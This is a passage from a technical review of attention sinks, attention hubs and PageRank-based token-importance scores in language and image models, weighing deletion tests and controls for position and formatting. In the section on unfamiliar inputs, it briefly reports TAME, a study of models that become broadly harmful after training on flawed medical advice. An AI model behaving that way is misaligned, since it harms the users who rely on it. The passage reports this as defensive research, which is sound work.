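The second and third rows separate position from meaning more cleanly than the line-break test does, because they change one and leave the other intact. Many other models have sinks without this circuit, since they lack either a query bias or position vectors of this kind.

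### Models with gated attention

Qiu and colleagues gave each head a gate that multiplies the head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which depend on the current token. A head can then pass on almost nothing without sending its attention to a sink. In their 15-billion-parameter model, the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and perplexity improved from 6.03 to 5.76. The share fell only to 36.4% with a gate that ignored the input, and to 30.1% with one that all heads shared. This fits the off-state account, since a head needs its own input-dependent gate to switch off at the right moments.

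Qwen3-Next uses this kind of gate (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026, *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*). In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) could not reproduce the gate's effect on sinks in models of about 1 million parameters, but a result from such small models is weak evidence about large ones. The same paper describes Kimi K3, in which 69 of 93 layers replace softmax attention with a running state of fixed size, so those layers have no softmax weights from which to build an attention graph.

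Gating does not remove the problem for PageRank. By the formula above, a first token that receives 4.8% of every later token's attention still gets 21% of the total score. The gate also acts after the head has computed its attention weights, so a head that the gate has switched off still has weights that sum to 1, and PageRank counts them in full. With unnormalized attention, a researcher would have to rescale each query's weights to sum to 1 before computing PageRank, which discards the model's measure of how much each query takes in.

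### Hubs beyond the first token

In *Exploring Attention Attractors in Large Language Models*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2026) looked at a much larger group of tokens. They ran Llama-2-7B on 232 texts of 4,096 tokens and called a token an attractor if it received at least 0.03% of the attention from later tokens. This threshold measures direct attention, not PageRank.

The threshold is low, since the average share in a text of that length is 0.024%. If the 0.03% refers to all the attention in a layer, roughly the first 1,200 tokens would exceed it under a causal mask even if every token spread its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. Some tokens may therefore count as attractors because they appear early in the text.

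In the early layers, the most frequent attractors were "the", periods and line breaks. Tokens this common would top the list even if attractors were a random sample. Frequency is a less likely explanation for the middle layers, where the apostrophe was the most frequent attractor in Llama-2 and Mistral. In Llama-3, the top attractors in the middle layers included "didn" and "don", which usually come just before an apostrophe.

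Wang and colleagues argue that attractors gather information from the preceding text and make it available for later predictions. One piece of evidence is that attractors spread their attention more evenly over distant tokens, while other tokens concentrate on their neighbors. Another is based on saliency, which is each attention weight multiplied by how strongly a small change in it would affect the model's prediction error. Saliency was higher from the context to attractors than between other tokens, and higher from attractors to the positions where the model makes its predictions.

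The saliency link from attractors to predictions is partly circular, because saliency includes the attention weight and the study selected attractors for receiving high weights. The link from context to attractors could partly reflect token position. An early token has fewer tokens to attend to, so it gives each of them more weight, and the threshold favors early tokens.

The pruning experiment is a more direct test. After the model had read the whole text, Wang and colleagues kept only the cache entries for the first four tokens and for the 256 most frequent tokens of a large web corpus, which halved the cache. One line of dialogue was reduced to "Here she in the said." If common words store information about their surroundings, the model should still answer questions from what is left. The table compares Llama-3-8B-Instruct's scores under this pruning with those under L2Norm, a method that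 discarded the same share of the cache but kept the tokens with the shortest vectors.

| Task | Full cache | L2Norm | Frequent tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 90.3 | 79.9 | 89.4 |
| SAMSum (summaries of chats) | 42.2 | 32.5 | 39.4 |
| GovReport (summaries of reports) | 28.8 | 24.8 | 20.5 |
| HotpotQA (questions across several documents) | 44.9 | 32.4 | 23.2 |
| Qasper (questions on scientific papers) | 31.8 | 15.3 | 8.2 |
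| TREC (sorting questions by type) | 73.5 | 63.5 | 5.0 |

The good results are surprising for a cache with so few meaningful words, and they suggest that the common words retain some information about the text. TriviaQA is the least convincing case, because a model can answer many of its questions from what it learned in training. Scores fell by half or more where the answer depends on details in the documents, as in HotpotQA and Qasper. Wang and colleagues didn't report a run that kept a random half of the tokens, so it is unclear how much of the success is specific to common words.

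### Class labels in TREC

The collapse on TREC led to the study's strongest evidence that heavily attended tokens can be task content. A TREC prompt contains example questions, each labeled by type, and the model has to label a new question. Wang and colleagues found that in some layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, such as 18 and 23, more than 40% of the label tokens were attractors. The label words define the possible answers, and they are neither common nor weak in meaning.

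The low threshold is less of a concern here because, on the long texts, attractors were numerous mainly in the first two layers and in layers 8 to 14. A rate above 40% in layers 18 and 23 is therefore probably far higher than the rate for ordinary tokens, although the paper gives no direct comparison on TREC prompts. This result does not fit the simplest version of the rival view, that only position and formatting determine which tokens draw attention.

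The figure is a form of recall, however, and it is modest, since up to 60% of the labels were not attractors even in the layers singled out. It does not show what share of the attractors were labels, which would be the precision. The score of 5.0 is also weak evidence that the labels themselves were critical, because the same pruning removed most of the words in the example questions.

A further experiment kept the tokens with the highest values in whichever dimension of their vectors best tracked attention. If the labels reliably drew the most attention, this rule should keep them. It scored 36.5 on TREC with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, about half the full-cache score. With Qwen2-7B-Instruct it scored 8.5, compared with 77.0 for the full cache. The rule is only a stand-in for attention, but these results give little reason to expect the finding about labels to hold across models.

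### Meaning and storage

A token can draw attention because of what it means or because of what the model has stored there. In the text "Anna keeps her passport upstairs. She works in Lyon," the word "upstairs" matters for its meaning, because it answers the question "Where is Anna's passport?" The period after it doesn't answer the question by itself, but it comes after all the words in the first sentence, so its vector can store the passport's location, and later tokens can get the location from there.

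Whether such a period is critical depends on when it is removed. If it is deleted from the text before the model reads it, the model can store the information at another token, and the answer will probably stay the same. If its cache entry is deleted afterwards, the stored information is lost too. A ranking that puts the period near the top could therefore be right about where the model holds the information but wrong about which input word determines the answer. Compressing the cache requires knowing where the information is held, while explaining the answer requires knowing which word determines it.

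A period may serve as a sink and a store at the same time. Sun and colleagues' massive-activation results seem to contradict the storage account, because replacing the extreme values at a period with constants did no harm. But they replaced only a few numbers in the period's vector, so the rest could still have held information about the text. Rizwan and colleagues point out that a sink that does nothing and one that holds information for later use produce the same attention pattern, so researchers can't tell them apart by attention weights alone.

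The causal mask prevents the first token from storing information about the rest of the prompt. In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) lifted this restriction at a single layer, so that the first token could attend to the whole prompt. Average accuracy on four image-understanding tests rose slightly, from 77.3% to 78.6% in Qwen3-VL-8B. Once the first token carried information about the prompt, it also became a weaker attention sink, and attention shifted to the prompt's content tokens.

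## How to tell a marker of task content from a position or formatting effect

Hubs can overlap with task-critical tokens because of position or formatting rather than content. If a prompt opens with its most important sentence, a ranking that favors early tokens will pick out that sentence regardless of its wording. A fair study has to compare hubs with other tokens that have similar positions and formatting, and then vary position, formatting and task one at a time.

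### Precision, recall and lift

In an invented example, a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which 20 are task-critical, and a researcher takes the 50 top-ranked tokens as hubs. Fifty tokens drawn at random would include 50 × 20/1,000 = 1 critical token on average. Suppose the hubs include five. Then

precision = 5/50 = 10%

recall = 5/20 = 25%

lift = 5/1 = 5

Lift is the number of hits divided by the number expected by chance. Even a perfect ranking would have a precision of only 40% here, because there are 20 critical tokens for 50 places.

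If the researcher draws sets of 50 tokens that match the hubs in position, type and frequency, and these sets contain four critical tokens on average, the hubs' advantage falls from 5 times to 5/4 = 1.25 times. One prompt isn't enough to establish this smaller advantage, because more than a third of the matched sets would contain five or more critical tokens by chance. Over 30 such prompts, the hubs' average would have a standard error of about 0.4 critical tokens, which is small enough to detect a true advantage of one token.

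| Test | Result that favors the claim | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare hubs with matched tokens | Hubs include clearly more critical tokens | Matched tokens do about as well |
| Move the critical passage | Its key words stay hubs wherever it stands | The text that takes its old place supplies the hubs |
| Change line breaks, punctuation or chat template | The same content words stay hubs | The hubs change although the answer does not |
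| Change the question | Words that answer the new question become hubs | The hubs stay the same although the answer changes |
| Exclude sinks | The remaining hubs still beat matched tokens | The advantage disappears |
| Compare with simpler scores | PageRank finds critical tokens that they miss | A simpler score does as well or better |

### Matched tokens

A good match for a hub that is a noun at position 300 is another noun of similar frequency a few places away. The first token has no such match, so its result needs to be reported separately.

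Even a comparison with random tokens can overturn a result. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested seven language models on four English tasks, using two scores to rank tokens. One score was based on attention and the other on gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in each token. The study kept only the top-ranked 20% of tokens, measured how much of the model's prediction survived, and compared this with 50 random sets of the same size. When it deleted the other tokens, the top-ranked ones beat fewer than half of the random sets in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and score, mostly with the gradient score.

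Those random sets matched the chosen tokens only in number. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, show why position and type matter too. They trained BERT-type classifiers on strings of 20 meaningless tokens, such as periods and commas in random order. The labels were also random, so there was nothing to learn, but the six scoring methods still favored particular positions and tokens more than random noise could explain. In one of the models, one method mostly chose the first position and another preferred periods to commas. None of the six methods ranks tokens by attention, but the same check would work for PageRank.

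Matching can also remove real signal. If the critical tokens are usually names, a score that is high for names helps find them, but a comparison with other names doesn't measure that benefit. A study should therefore report the lift over random tokens as well as the lift over matched ones.

### Moving the passage or changing its format

To test position, a researcher can swap the critical passage with a filler passage of the same length, so that every other token stays in place. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, did something similar with whole documents. They gave Vicuna, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. When that document was in the middle, it was among the three most attended in 21% of cases, compared with 15% by chance. After they subtracted the attention that a dummy document received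 in each position, the figure rose to 68%.

Attention therefore contained information about relevance, but position hid most of it. The subtraction assumes that the effects of position and relevance are additive. This assumption held fairly well. The difference in attention between two documents at one position had a rank correlation of 0.76 with their difference at another.

Correction does not always work this well. In *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking*, Karypis, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues (2026) scored documents by the attention they received from the question, then shuffled the documents and scored them again. Across three models and two datasets, the rank correlation between old and new scores was only 0.18 to 0.29. Subtracting the attention measured with "N/A" in place of the question raised the correlation to between 0.30 and 0.49, so document order still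 had a large effect.

The problem is also smaller in some models. In *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026) sorted about 166 documents by raw attention from the first generated token. In one Llama-2 model, the right document came about one place from the top on average, and correcting for position made no difference. In another, the correction raised answer accuracy from 47% to 56%, but they had chosen its settings on the same test questions.

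Formatting is harder to vary in isolation, because it can change how well the model does the task. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates the example questions in a prompt. Across 30 characters, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, varied by 18 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 29 points in Gemma-2-9B. On a dictionary-lookup task, the separators that worked well also drew more attention to the tokens needed for the answer. So a format change that moves the hubs may also have changed how the model solves the task. To avoid this, a study can compare rankings only on prompts that the model answers correctly in both formats.

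### Changing the question

Suppose a passage gives the location of Anna's passport and the name of her employer. Asking first about the passport and then about the employer changes which words are critical but leaves the passage unchanged. "Anna" may be critical for both questions, so its rank need not change, and the test applies only to words that matter for one question but not the other.

The researcher should run each question both before and after the passage. The causal mask prevents passage tokens from attending to a question that comes after them, so in that order, a hub ranking that stays the same across questions is only weak evidence against the claim that hubs mark task content. The same result is much stronger evidence against the claim when the question comes first.

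A blank question can replace the second one. *ReAttn* (2026) scores each document by how much its attention changes when a real question replaces a blank one. But the rest of the prompt may still reveal the task. Karypis and colleagues tested this on questions that each came with a long description of the user. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of Gemma-3-4B's document ranking was 0.578 with no correction. It fell to 0.275 when they subtracted the attention from a prompt with a blank question and the description left in, and rose to 0.825 when that prompt contained neither. The description alone had drawn attention to the relevant documents, so subtracting its effect removed real signal.

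*Learning from Emptiness* (2026) uses the reverse control, which keeps the question and removes the documents' text. Any preference the model still shows among the document numbers must come from position or labeling. The paper measures this preference in the model's output probabilities, but a researcher could run the same test with PageRank by replacing the documents with neutral filler of equal length.

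Words that change the correct answer do not always change the model's answer. *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models* (2026) altered instructions with phrases such as "least probable", which reverse the task. One model, LLaGA, gave these key words less attention than any other group of tokens. It adapted to the new instructions less well than a model that attended to the key words more. The low attention may have correctly reflected how little LLaGA used them. A study should therefore identify critical tokens by their effect on the model's answers.

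### Excluding sinks

The rule for finding sinks should not depend on the ranking being tested. The survey of attention sinks by Su and colleagues describes a rule that flags tokens that receive many times the average total attention, for instance 1,000 times. No token in a prompt of fewer than 1,000 tokens can reach that threshold, but a much lower one could also remove content words that are hubs.

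*On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies sinks by looking for tokens whose internal vectors point in almost the same direction as the first token's. In DeepSeek-14B, two tokens of the chat template were sinks from the start. Other sinks formed only in the middle layers, at positions as late as 9,530, and lasted 2 to 22 layers. Excluding only the first token would leave all of these sinks in the analysis.

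PageRank scores also depend on whether the researcher removes the sinks before or after computing them. Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, studied a translation model in which only 9% to 17% of the attention to the source sentence went to content words. They dropped all other tokens and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1. If the first token of a causal attention graph were removed this way, the second could attend only to itself and would become the new absorbing state. In a five-token text with even attention and a damping factor of 0.85, its PageRank would rise from 0.111 to 0.770. It is safer to compute PageRank on the full graph and then drop the sinks from the list, or to recompute the position baseline for the reduced graph. Using a model without sinks avoids this choice, but the causal mask still affects the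 scores.

### Simpler scores

PageRank needs more computation than reading the attention weights directly, so to be worth using, it should find critical tokens that simpler scores miss. In the earlier five-token example, tokens 4 and 5 each gave 60% of their attention to token 3. Attention from the last token ranks token 3 first. Total attention received ranks it second, with 1.53 against 2.23 for the first token. Raw PageRank ranks it third.

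As a baseline, *GraphGhost* (2025) uses the attention that each input token receives from the whole generated answer in the final layer, which is close to the first of these scores. Recency is an even simpler baseline. According to *Pay Attention to What You Need* (2023), the first token and those near the current one often account for over 70% of accumulated attention, so a rule that picks these tokens by position alone may agree closely with an attention ranking. Kim and Park found that personalised PageRank predicted later attention better than simpler scores did in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, but they did not use known critical tokens in that comparison.

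### General damage and unfamiliar inputs

Deleting a sink can damage the model on any text, so a drop in accuracy after deleting a hub does not prove that the hub mattered for the task. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) gradually shrank the first token's value vector in Llama-3.1-8B, and the model's predictions of ordinary web text became steadily worse. When they deleted the most attended tokens without protecting the sinks, the models they tested collapsed immediately. Deleting sinks can also make a good importance score look bad. Most scores ranked several of Qwen3-8B's sinks low, so removing the lowest-ranked tokens damaged the model early.

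An unrelated control task can separate the two kinds of damage. Suppose a prompt contains a passage about Anna's passport and another about train times, and the model answers questions on each with 90% accuracy. These figures are invented:

| Tokens deleted | Passport accuracy | Train accuracy | Extra drop on passport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinks | 40% | 42% | 2 points |
| Words giving the passport's location | 35% | 89% | 54 points |

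Both deletions cut passport accuracy by at least 50 points, but only the second has an effect specific to the passport question. If accuracy falls to zero on both tasks, the comparison is uninformative, so the researcher needs a smaller deletion.

*TAME* (2026) used a related comparison in training. It studied models that become broadly harmful after learning from flawed medical advice, and stopped the model from learning from selected tokens in that advice. This worsened prediction of the overconfident, reassuring language it targeted 3.7 times as much as excluding random tokens did, but worsened prediction of medical content only 1.3 times as much. Some of that gap follows automatically from not training the model on the excluded tokens.

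Deletion can also produce text unlike anything the model was trained on. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore counts a masking test as valid only if training included masked inputs. Basu and Chakraborty show that results can depend heavily on whether words are deleted or replaced. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the tokens that a Llama-3.2 model attended to most beat 86.4% of random sets when they deleted the other words, but 42.6% when they replaced those words with words from other examples.

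*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks attention to the chosen tokens instead of deleting them, so every other token keeps its position, but this may still put the model in an unfamiliar state. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) ranked explanation methods under several kinds of change to the input. For a model without task-specific training, the rankings agreed well across three ways of rewriting the text fluently, but poorly when the changes were erased words, mask symbols or blocked attention. A test should therefore use a natural edit where possible, such as changing "upstairs" to "downstairs".

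### Critical tokens that look harmless

A token can matter for a task even if deleting it changes nothing. The model may already know the answer from training, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. Using invented facts avoids this problem, since the model can't have learned where a fictional Anna keeps her passport.

The model may also have copied the token's content to later tokens, so deleting the original token's cache entry may have no effect. *DoPR* (2026) builds on this possibility by training a model to pass all the document information needed to answer a question through a few heavily attended tokens. A model without this training may make less complete copies. Changing the word before the model reads the text avoids the problem, because any copies then contain the new word.

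When a prompt repeats a fact, researchers need to delete its mentions together, because deleting one at a time would make each look unimportant. Testing every pair of tokens is rarely practical, since a 1,000-token prompt has 499,500 pairs, so researchers have to choose groups by content, such as all mentions of one fact.

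## Deletion tests of attention and PageRank scores

In a deletion test, researchers mask or remove the highest-scoring tokens and measure how much the model's output changes. On BERT-type classifiers, PageRank finds influential tokens somewhat better than raw attention, and the best methods also use gradients. In models that generate text, direct attention from the end of the prompt does well on some tasks. Attention rollout, which also counts indirect paths, does much worse.

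### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were debating whether attention explains a model's output before they applied PageRank to attention. As Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) recount in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Jain and Wallace found in 2019 that attention weights correlated poorly with gradients, and that large changes to the weights often barely changed the output. Serrano and Smith found that year that attention weights predicted the effect of setting a weight to zero, but that gradients predicted it better. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied, also in 2019, that the answer depends on how one defines an explanation, and that a fair test must consider the whole model. In 2020, Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input through all the layers. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers. Attention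 flow treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates the maximum flow between each input token and the output.

### PageRank on BERT-type classifiers

PR-XAI, the method of Azarkhalili and colleagues, applies PageRank to all the layers of a classifier at once. Its graph has a separate node for each token at each layer, plus one extra set of nodes, so a six-token input to a six-layer model gives 6 × 7 = 42 nodes. Edges connect the tokens of neighboring layers in both directions. The damping factor is 0.85, and the jumps land evenly on all nodes. The method has three variants, which differ in the strength of the edges:

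- PR-A uses attention weights, averaged over heads.
- PR-G uses the gradient of each attention weight, which measures how strongly a small change in that weight would change the classifier's output. Negative gradients count as zero.
- PR-AG multiplies each weight by its gradient, so an edge is strong only if the weight is large and the output is sensitive to it.

The tests covered five datasets: short film reviews (SST2), long film reviews (IMDB), Yelp reviews, Amazon reviews and news stories sorted by topic (AG News). Each had its own trained BERT classifier. Azarkhalili and colleagues replaced the top-ranked 10% of tokens with BERT's mask marker, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. The table shows the average drop in the probability of the model's original label. A larger drop means the ranking found more influential tokens. The last column was calculated for this report.

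| Ranking | SST2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 | 0.298 |
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 | 0.343 |
| PageRank on attention (PR-A) | 0.372 | 0.361 | 0.394 | 0.387 | 0.381 | 0.379 |
| Attention and gradients, no PageRank (AttGrads) | 0.367 | 0.337 | 0.423 | 0.419 | 0.348 | 0.379 |
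| Attention, gradients and token vectors, no PageRank (AttCAT) | 0.405 | 0.371 | 0.431 | 0.427 | 0.387 | 0.404 |
| PageRank on attention × gradient (PR-AG) | 0.412 | 0.380 | 0.437 | 0.443 | 0.402 | 0.415 |

PageRank therefore adds about 0.036 on average to raw attention's score. Combining attention with gradients adds the same amount, and AttCAT, a more elaborate gradient method, adds 0.061 without PageRank. PR-AG, which uses both PageRank and gradients, did best on every dataset except Yelp, where PartialLRP did best, at 0.443. PR-AG's lead over AttCAT is only about 0.01. On DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, PR-A and raw attention tied on SST2 at 0.355, and AttCAT beat PR-AG.

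A fall in probability doesn't always change the predicted label. Azarkhalili and colleagues also measured the classifiers' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, after masking. A lower score means a better token ranking. PR-A did worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets (on AG News, it scored 0.73 and raw attention 0.65), while PR-AG did better on all five. The raw-attention figures may contain an error, since on four datasets they match those of a gradient method on all four measures reported. As they stand, the results don't support using PageRank on attention alone.

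In one of the paper's examples, "it is not too fast and not too slow", PR-A gave nearly equal scores to all the tokens. PR-AG, which also uses gradients, gave high scores to both uses of "not" and to "fast" and "slow", and low scores to words such as "it" and "and".

### How much the random walk contributes

The published algorithm gives the edge between two nodes the same strength in both directions, so the graph is effectively undirected. A random walk without jumps on an undirected graph visits each node in proportion to the total strength of its edges. For a node in the middle layers of PR-A, that total is the attention the token receives in one layer plus the attention it gives in another, and the attention it gives sums to 1. Without jumps, PageRank would therefore rank the tokens within such a layer by attention received alone, and attention from important tokens would count no more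 than attention from other tokens.

Jumps change the scores only moderately in a simple case. Suppose a one-layer model has three tokens, and every token gives 60% of its attention to the first, 30% to the second and 10% to the third. Without jumps, the three receiving nodes score 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. With jumps, at a damping factor of 0.85, they score 0.28, 0.15 and 0.07, and their order stays the same.

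PR-A's gain over raw attention may therefore come from how it pools layers rather than from following chains of attention. Comparing it with the sum of the same edges, without PageRank, would settle this. Azarkhalili and colleagues describe their raw-attention baseline only as direct aggregation without propagation, so it is unclear whether it pools the layers in the same way. They attribute PR-AG's success on long reviews to its ability to capture indirect links between distant words. In a test on a newer encoder, PR-AG's lead over AttCAT grew with review length, from 0.011 in the shortest group to 0.031 when all lengths were included, but that test did not include PR-A.

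### Padding with neutral text

In another experiment, Azarkhalili and colleagues added neutral sentences before and after each of 5,000 IMDB reviews. A good ranking should still favor the same words of the review. The table shows the share of the top-ranked 10% of tokens that stayed the same.

| Ranking | 50–100 tokens of padding | 100–200 tokens of padding |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.67 | 0.61 |
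| AttCAT | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| KernelShap | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| PR-AG | 0.78 | 0.71 |

KernelShap estimates each token's importance by running the model on many partly masked versions of the text. PR-AG was the most stable of the four methods, but the experiment again left out PR-A. Neutral padding should have little effect on the classifier's output, so gradients alone would tend to give it a low rank. The result therefore can't show that PageRank made the difference.

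PR-XAI applies only to encoders such as BERT, and its choice of tasks also limits how far the results apply to prompts with a single answer. In a long review, many words point to the same label, so a ranking can score well by finding some of them and missing others. The baselines also don't include a random ranking, so the figures don't show how much of each drop would occur if the masked tokens were chosen at random.

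### TokenRank on images

Erel and colleagues tested PageRank, which they call TokenRank, on image classifiers. They ranked the image patches separately for each attention head, then blocked attention in that head to more and more of the top-ranked patches. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve, as a fraction of the original accuracy, averaged over several models of each type. A lower figure means accuracy fell faster.

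| Patches masked first | ViT | CLIP | DINOv1 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Most total attention received | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Highest TokenRank | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

Both rankings did far better than chance, and TokenRank beat total attention by 0.01 to 0.07. TokenRank's graph is directed, unlike PR-XAI's, so following attention over several steps can substantially change the ranking.

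These results transfer poorly to models that generate text. The image models have no causal mask, so the walk has no built-in drift towards one end of the input. Erel and colleagues also never masked the class token, which gathers information about the whole image, because it ranked highest in almost every head and layer and removing it caused an extreme drop in accuracy. They exempted registers, extra tokens that some DINOv2 models have, for the same reason. The comparison therefore covers only ordinary patches and excludes the strongest hub. They also masked patches only in the first half of the layers, because accuracy fell too steeply when they masked more.

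Erel and colleagues also ran an experiment with a known right answer. They used attention in FLUX, an image generator, to mark the part of a picture that a word such as "cat" refers to, then measured how well the marked area matched the object. Direct attention from the word scored 82.6. Following that attention for a second step raised the score to 93.7, and a third step raised it to 94.0. In the reverse direction, from patches that attend to the word, one, two and three steps scored 87.2, 94.3 and 89.8. They attribute the final drop to the tendency of longer reverse walks to end up in the background.

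A short walk from a word that names the target can thus add useful information. Such a walk is closer to personalised PageRank than to ordinary PageRank.

### Attention weight, value size and direction

The attention weight sets how much of a token's value vector a head takes in, but the effect also depends on the vector itself. The contribution weights of Cunningham and Muça Cirone combine three factors:

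cᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ × (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) × cos(oᵢ, vⱼ)

Here vⱼ is the value vector after the head's output matrix transforms it, oᵢ is the resulting output at token i, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The cosine is 1 if the value and the output point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For a single head, the contributions to each output sum to 1, but some can be negative.

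In this invented example, a head takes in three tokens, and its output is (2, 0).

| Token | Attention weight | Value vector | Length relative to output | Cosine | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.60 | (−1, 0) | 0.50 | −1.00 | −0.30 |
| "upstairs" | 0.30 | (8, 1) | 4.03 | 0.99 | 1.20 |
| "keeps" | 0.10 | (2, −3) | 1.80 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

The sink gets twice as much attention as "upstairs" but weakens the output. "Upstairs" contributes 120% of the output, and the sink cancels a quarter of that contribution. PageRank on attention weights would ignore both the length and the direction of the value vectors.

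Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared four scores on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B: attention alone, attention times value length, that product divided by the length of the output, and the size of the contribution weight regardless of sign. They removed tokens by setting their value vectors to zero in each layer, then measured how much worse the models predicted mathematics problems. Contribution weights were best at finding both the tokens that mattered and those that didn't, for every model and removal rate. Raw attention did worst overall, and adding direction to the score improved the results more than adding length. The order was broadly the same on educational web text.

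Token position may explain part of raw attention's weakness. The study scores each token by the average attention it gets from itself and all later tokens. Averaging keeps early tokens from scoring higher just because more tokens follow them, but they still have an advantage because they compete with fewer tokens for attention early in the text. If each token in a 512-token text spread its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, the second token would still score about 5.8 times as high as the last one.

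Most of these tests measured general prediction rather than performance on a task. Cunningham and Muça Cirone also tested Llama-3.1-8B on question-answering and reasoning benchmarks while removing the lowest-ranked tokens. Accuracy held up at higher removal rates with contribution weights than with the other scores. This supports using contribution weights as a guide to what a model can discard, although zeroing a value vector in a late layer may also remove information that came from other words.

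### What sinks do to the result

The main tests protected sinks from removal. Raw attention ranks sinks highest, and removing them makes the models collapse. A standard deletion test would count that collapse as a success, so raw attention could have looked like an excellent score if sinks had been removable. Contribution weights rank sinks lower, so when sinks can be removed, damage increases more gradually than with raw attention.

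In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the first token received 63% of the attention on average but supplied 24% of the output by this measure. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention alone explained 45% of the variation in contributions for later tokens, but only 8% for the first token. Attention and direction together explained 83% for later tokens.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone report that sinks have some effect on a head's output. The first token's value vector tends to point away from those of the other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2, while the others are slightly aligned with one another, at about 0.2. Many small attention weights can therefore add up to an unwanted shift in the head's output, in the direction the ordinary tokens share, which the sink partly cancels. When the researchers set the sink's value vector to zero, the outputs of weakly active heads moved in that direction.

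A head's output can therefore be shortest when the sink gets less than all of its attention. Suppose that the other tokens' combined value has length 1, the sink's has length 0.3, and the cosine between them is −0.2. The output is then shortest, at about 0.27, when the sink gets 88% of the attention. At 100%, its length is 0.3. In this example, the output is short mainly because the sink's value vector is short, and cancellation reduces it only slightly further.

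Suppressing noise is useful for almost any text, so this role is no evidence that a sink is task-critical.

### Direct and indirect attention in text-generating models

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence on whether following attention over many steps helps, in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on completing factual statements, answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) and judging film reviews. They zeroed the input vectors of either the top-ranked tokens or all the others. If the ranking is good, the probability of the right next token should fall in the first case and stay high in the second. The score below is the difference between the two results over a range of sizes for the top-ranked set, so higher is better.

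| Ranking | Facts | SQuAD | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Attention from the last token, averaged over layers | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Integrated gradients add up the model's gradients as the input changes from a blank baseline to the real text. The last row shows the paper's own method, which traces the predicted token back through the model's attention and feed-forward layers. On SQuAD, simple attention from the last token came close to the paper's method and beat integrated gradients. This is strong evidence that attention from the last token can point to task-critical text when the answer lies in one short span.

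Rollout did far worse than direct attention, and on factual statements it did worse than chance. Like PageRank, rollout counts indirect paths, which under a causal mask lead back towards the start of the text. Unlike PageRank, it uses each layer's attention table only once, so the result doesn't prove that PageRank would fail in the same way. But it counts against the assumption that including indirect paths gives a better measure of importance.

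The tests had some protection against attention sinks because Jantsch and colleagues did not remove special tokens from factual statements, and for SQuAD and the reviews they removed tokens only from the passage or review. However, zeroed vectors are unnatural inputs, which may affect some rankings more than others.

Attention did less well in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026). Huang and Chan examined an existing test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score, and found that methods do better on it when they give high scores to many words. On IMDB reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and attention scores kept 17, so random scores got the better result, 0.132 against 0.052. Huang and Chan corrected this by rescaling the scores so that every method kept the same expected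 number of words.

They then tested a Llama model and a Mistral model on three classification datasets and two sets of open-ended writing tasks. When high-scoring words were more likely to be kept, last-layer attention did better than random scores, averaging 0.493 against 0.427 in one model and 0.461 against 0.365 in the other. When high-scoring words were more likely to be deleted, attention did about the same as random scores, at 0.768 against 0.779 and 0.507 against 0.499.

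The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. In Jantsch and colleagues' study, too, attention had only a small advantage on film reviews, because the evidence for a judgment is spread over many words. Huang and Chan used mostly tasks of this kind and took attention only from the last layer.

### Learning which heads to use

Averaging all heads gives an irrelevant head as much say as one that finds the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead learn from deletion tests how far to rely on each head. Their method, AT2, gives each part s of the input the score

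score(s) = Σ θₗₕ aₗₕ(s)

where aₗₕ(s) is the attention that the generated answer gives to s in head h of layer l, and θₗₕ is a learned coefficient for that head. To find the coefficients, they took 2,000 training examples and ran each one 32 times, blocking attention to a random half of the input on average. They then fitted the coefficients so that the scores predicted how the probability of the original answer changed.

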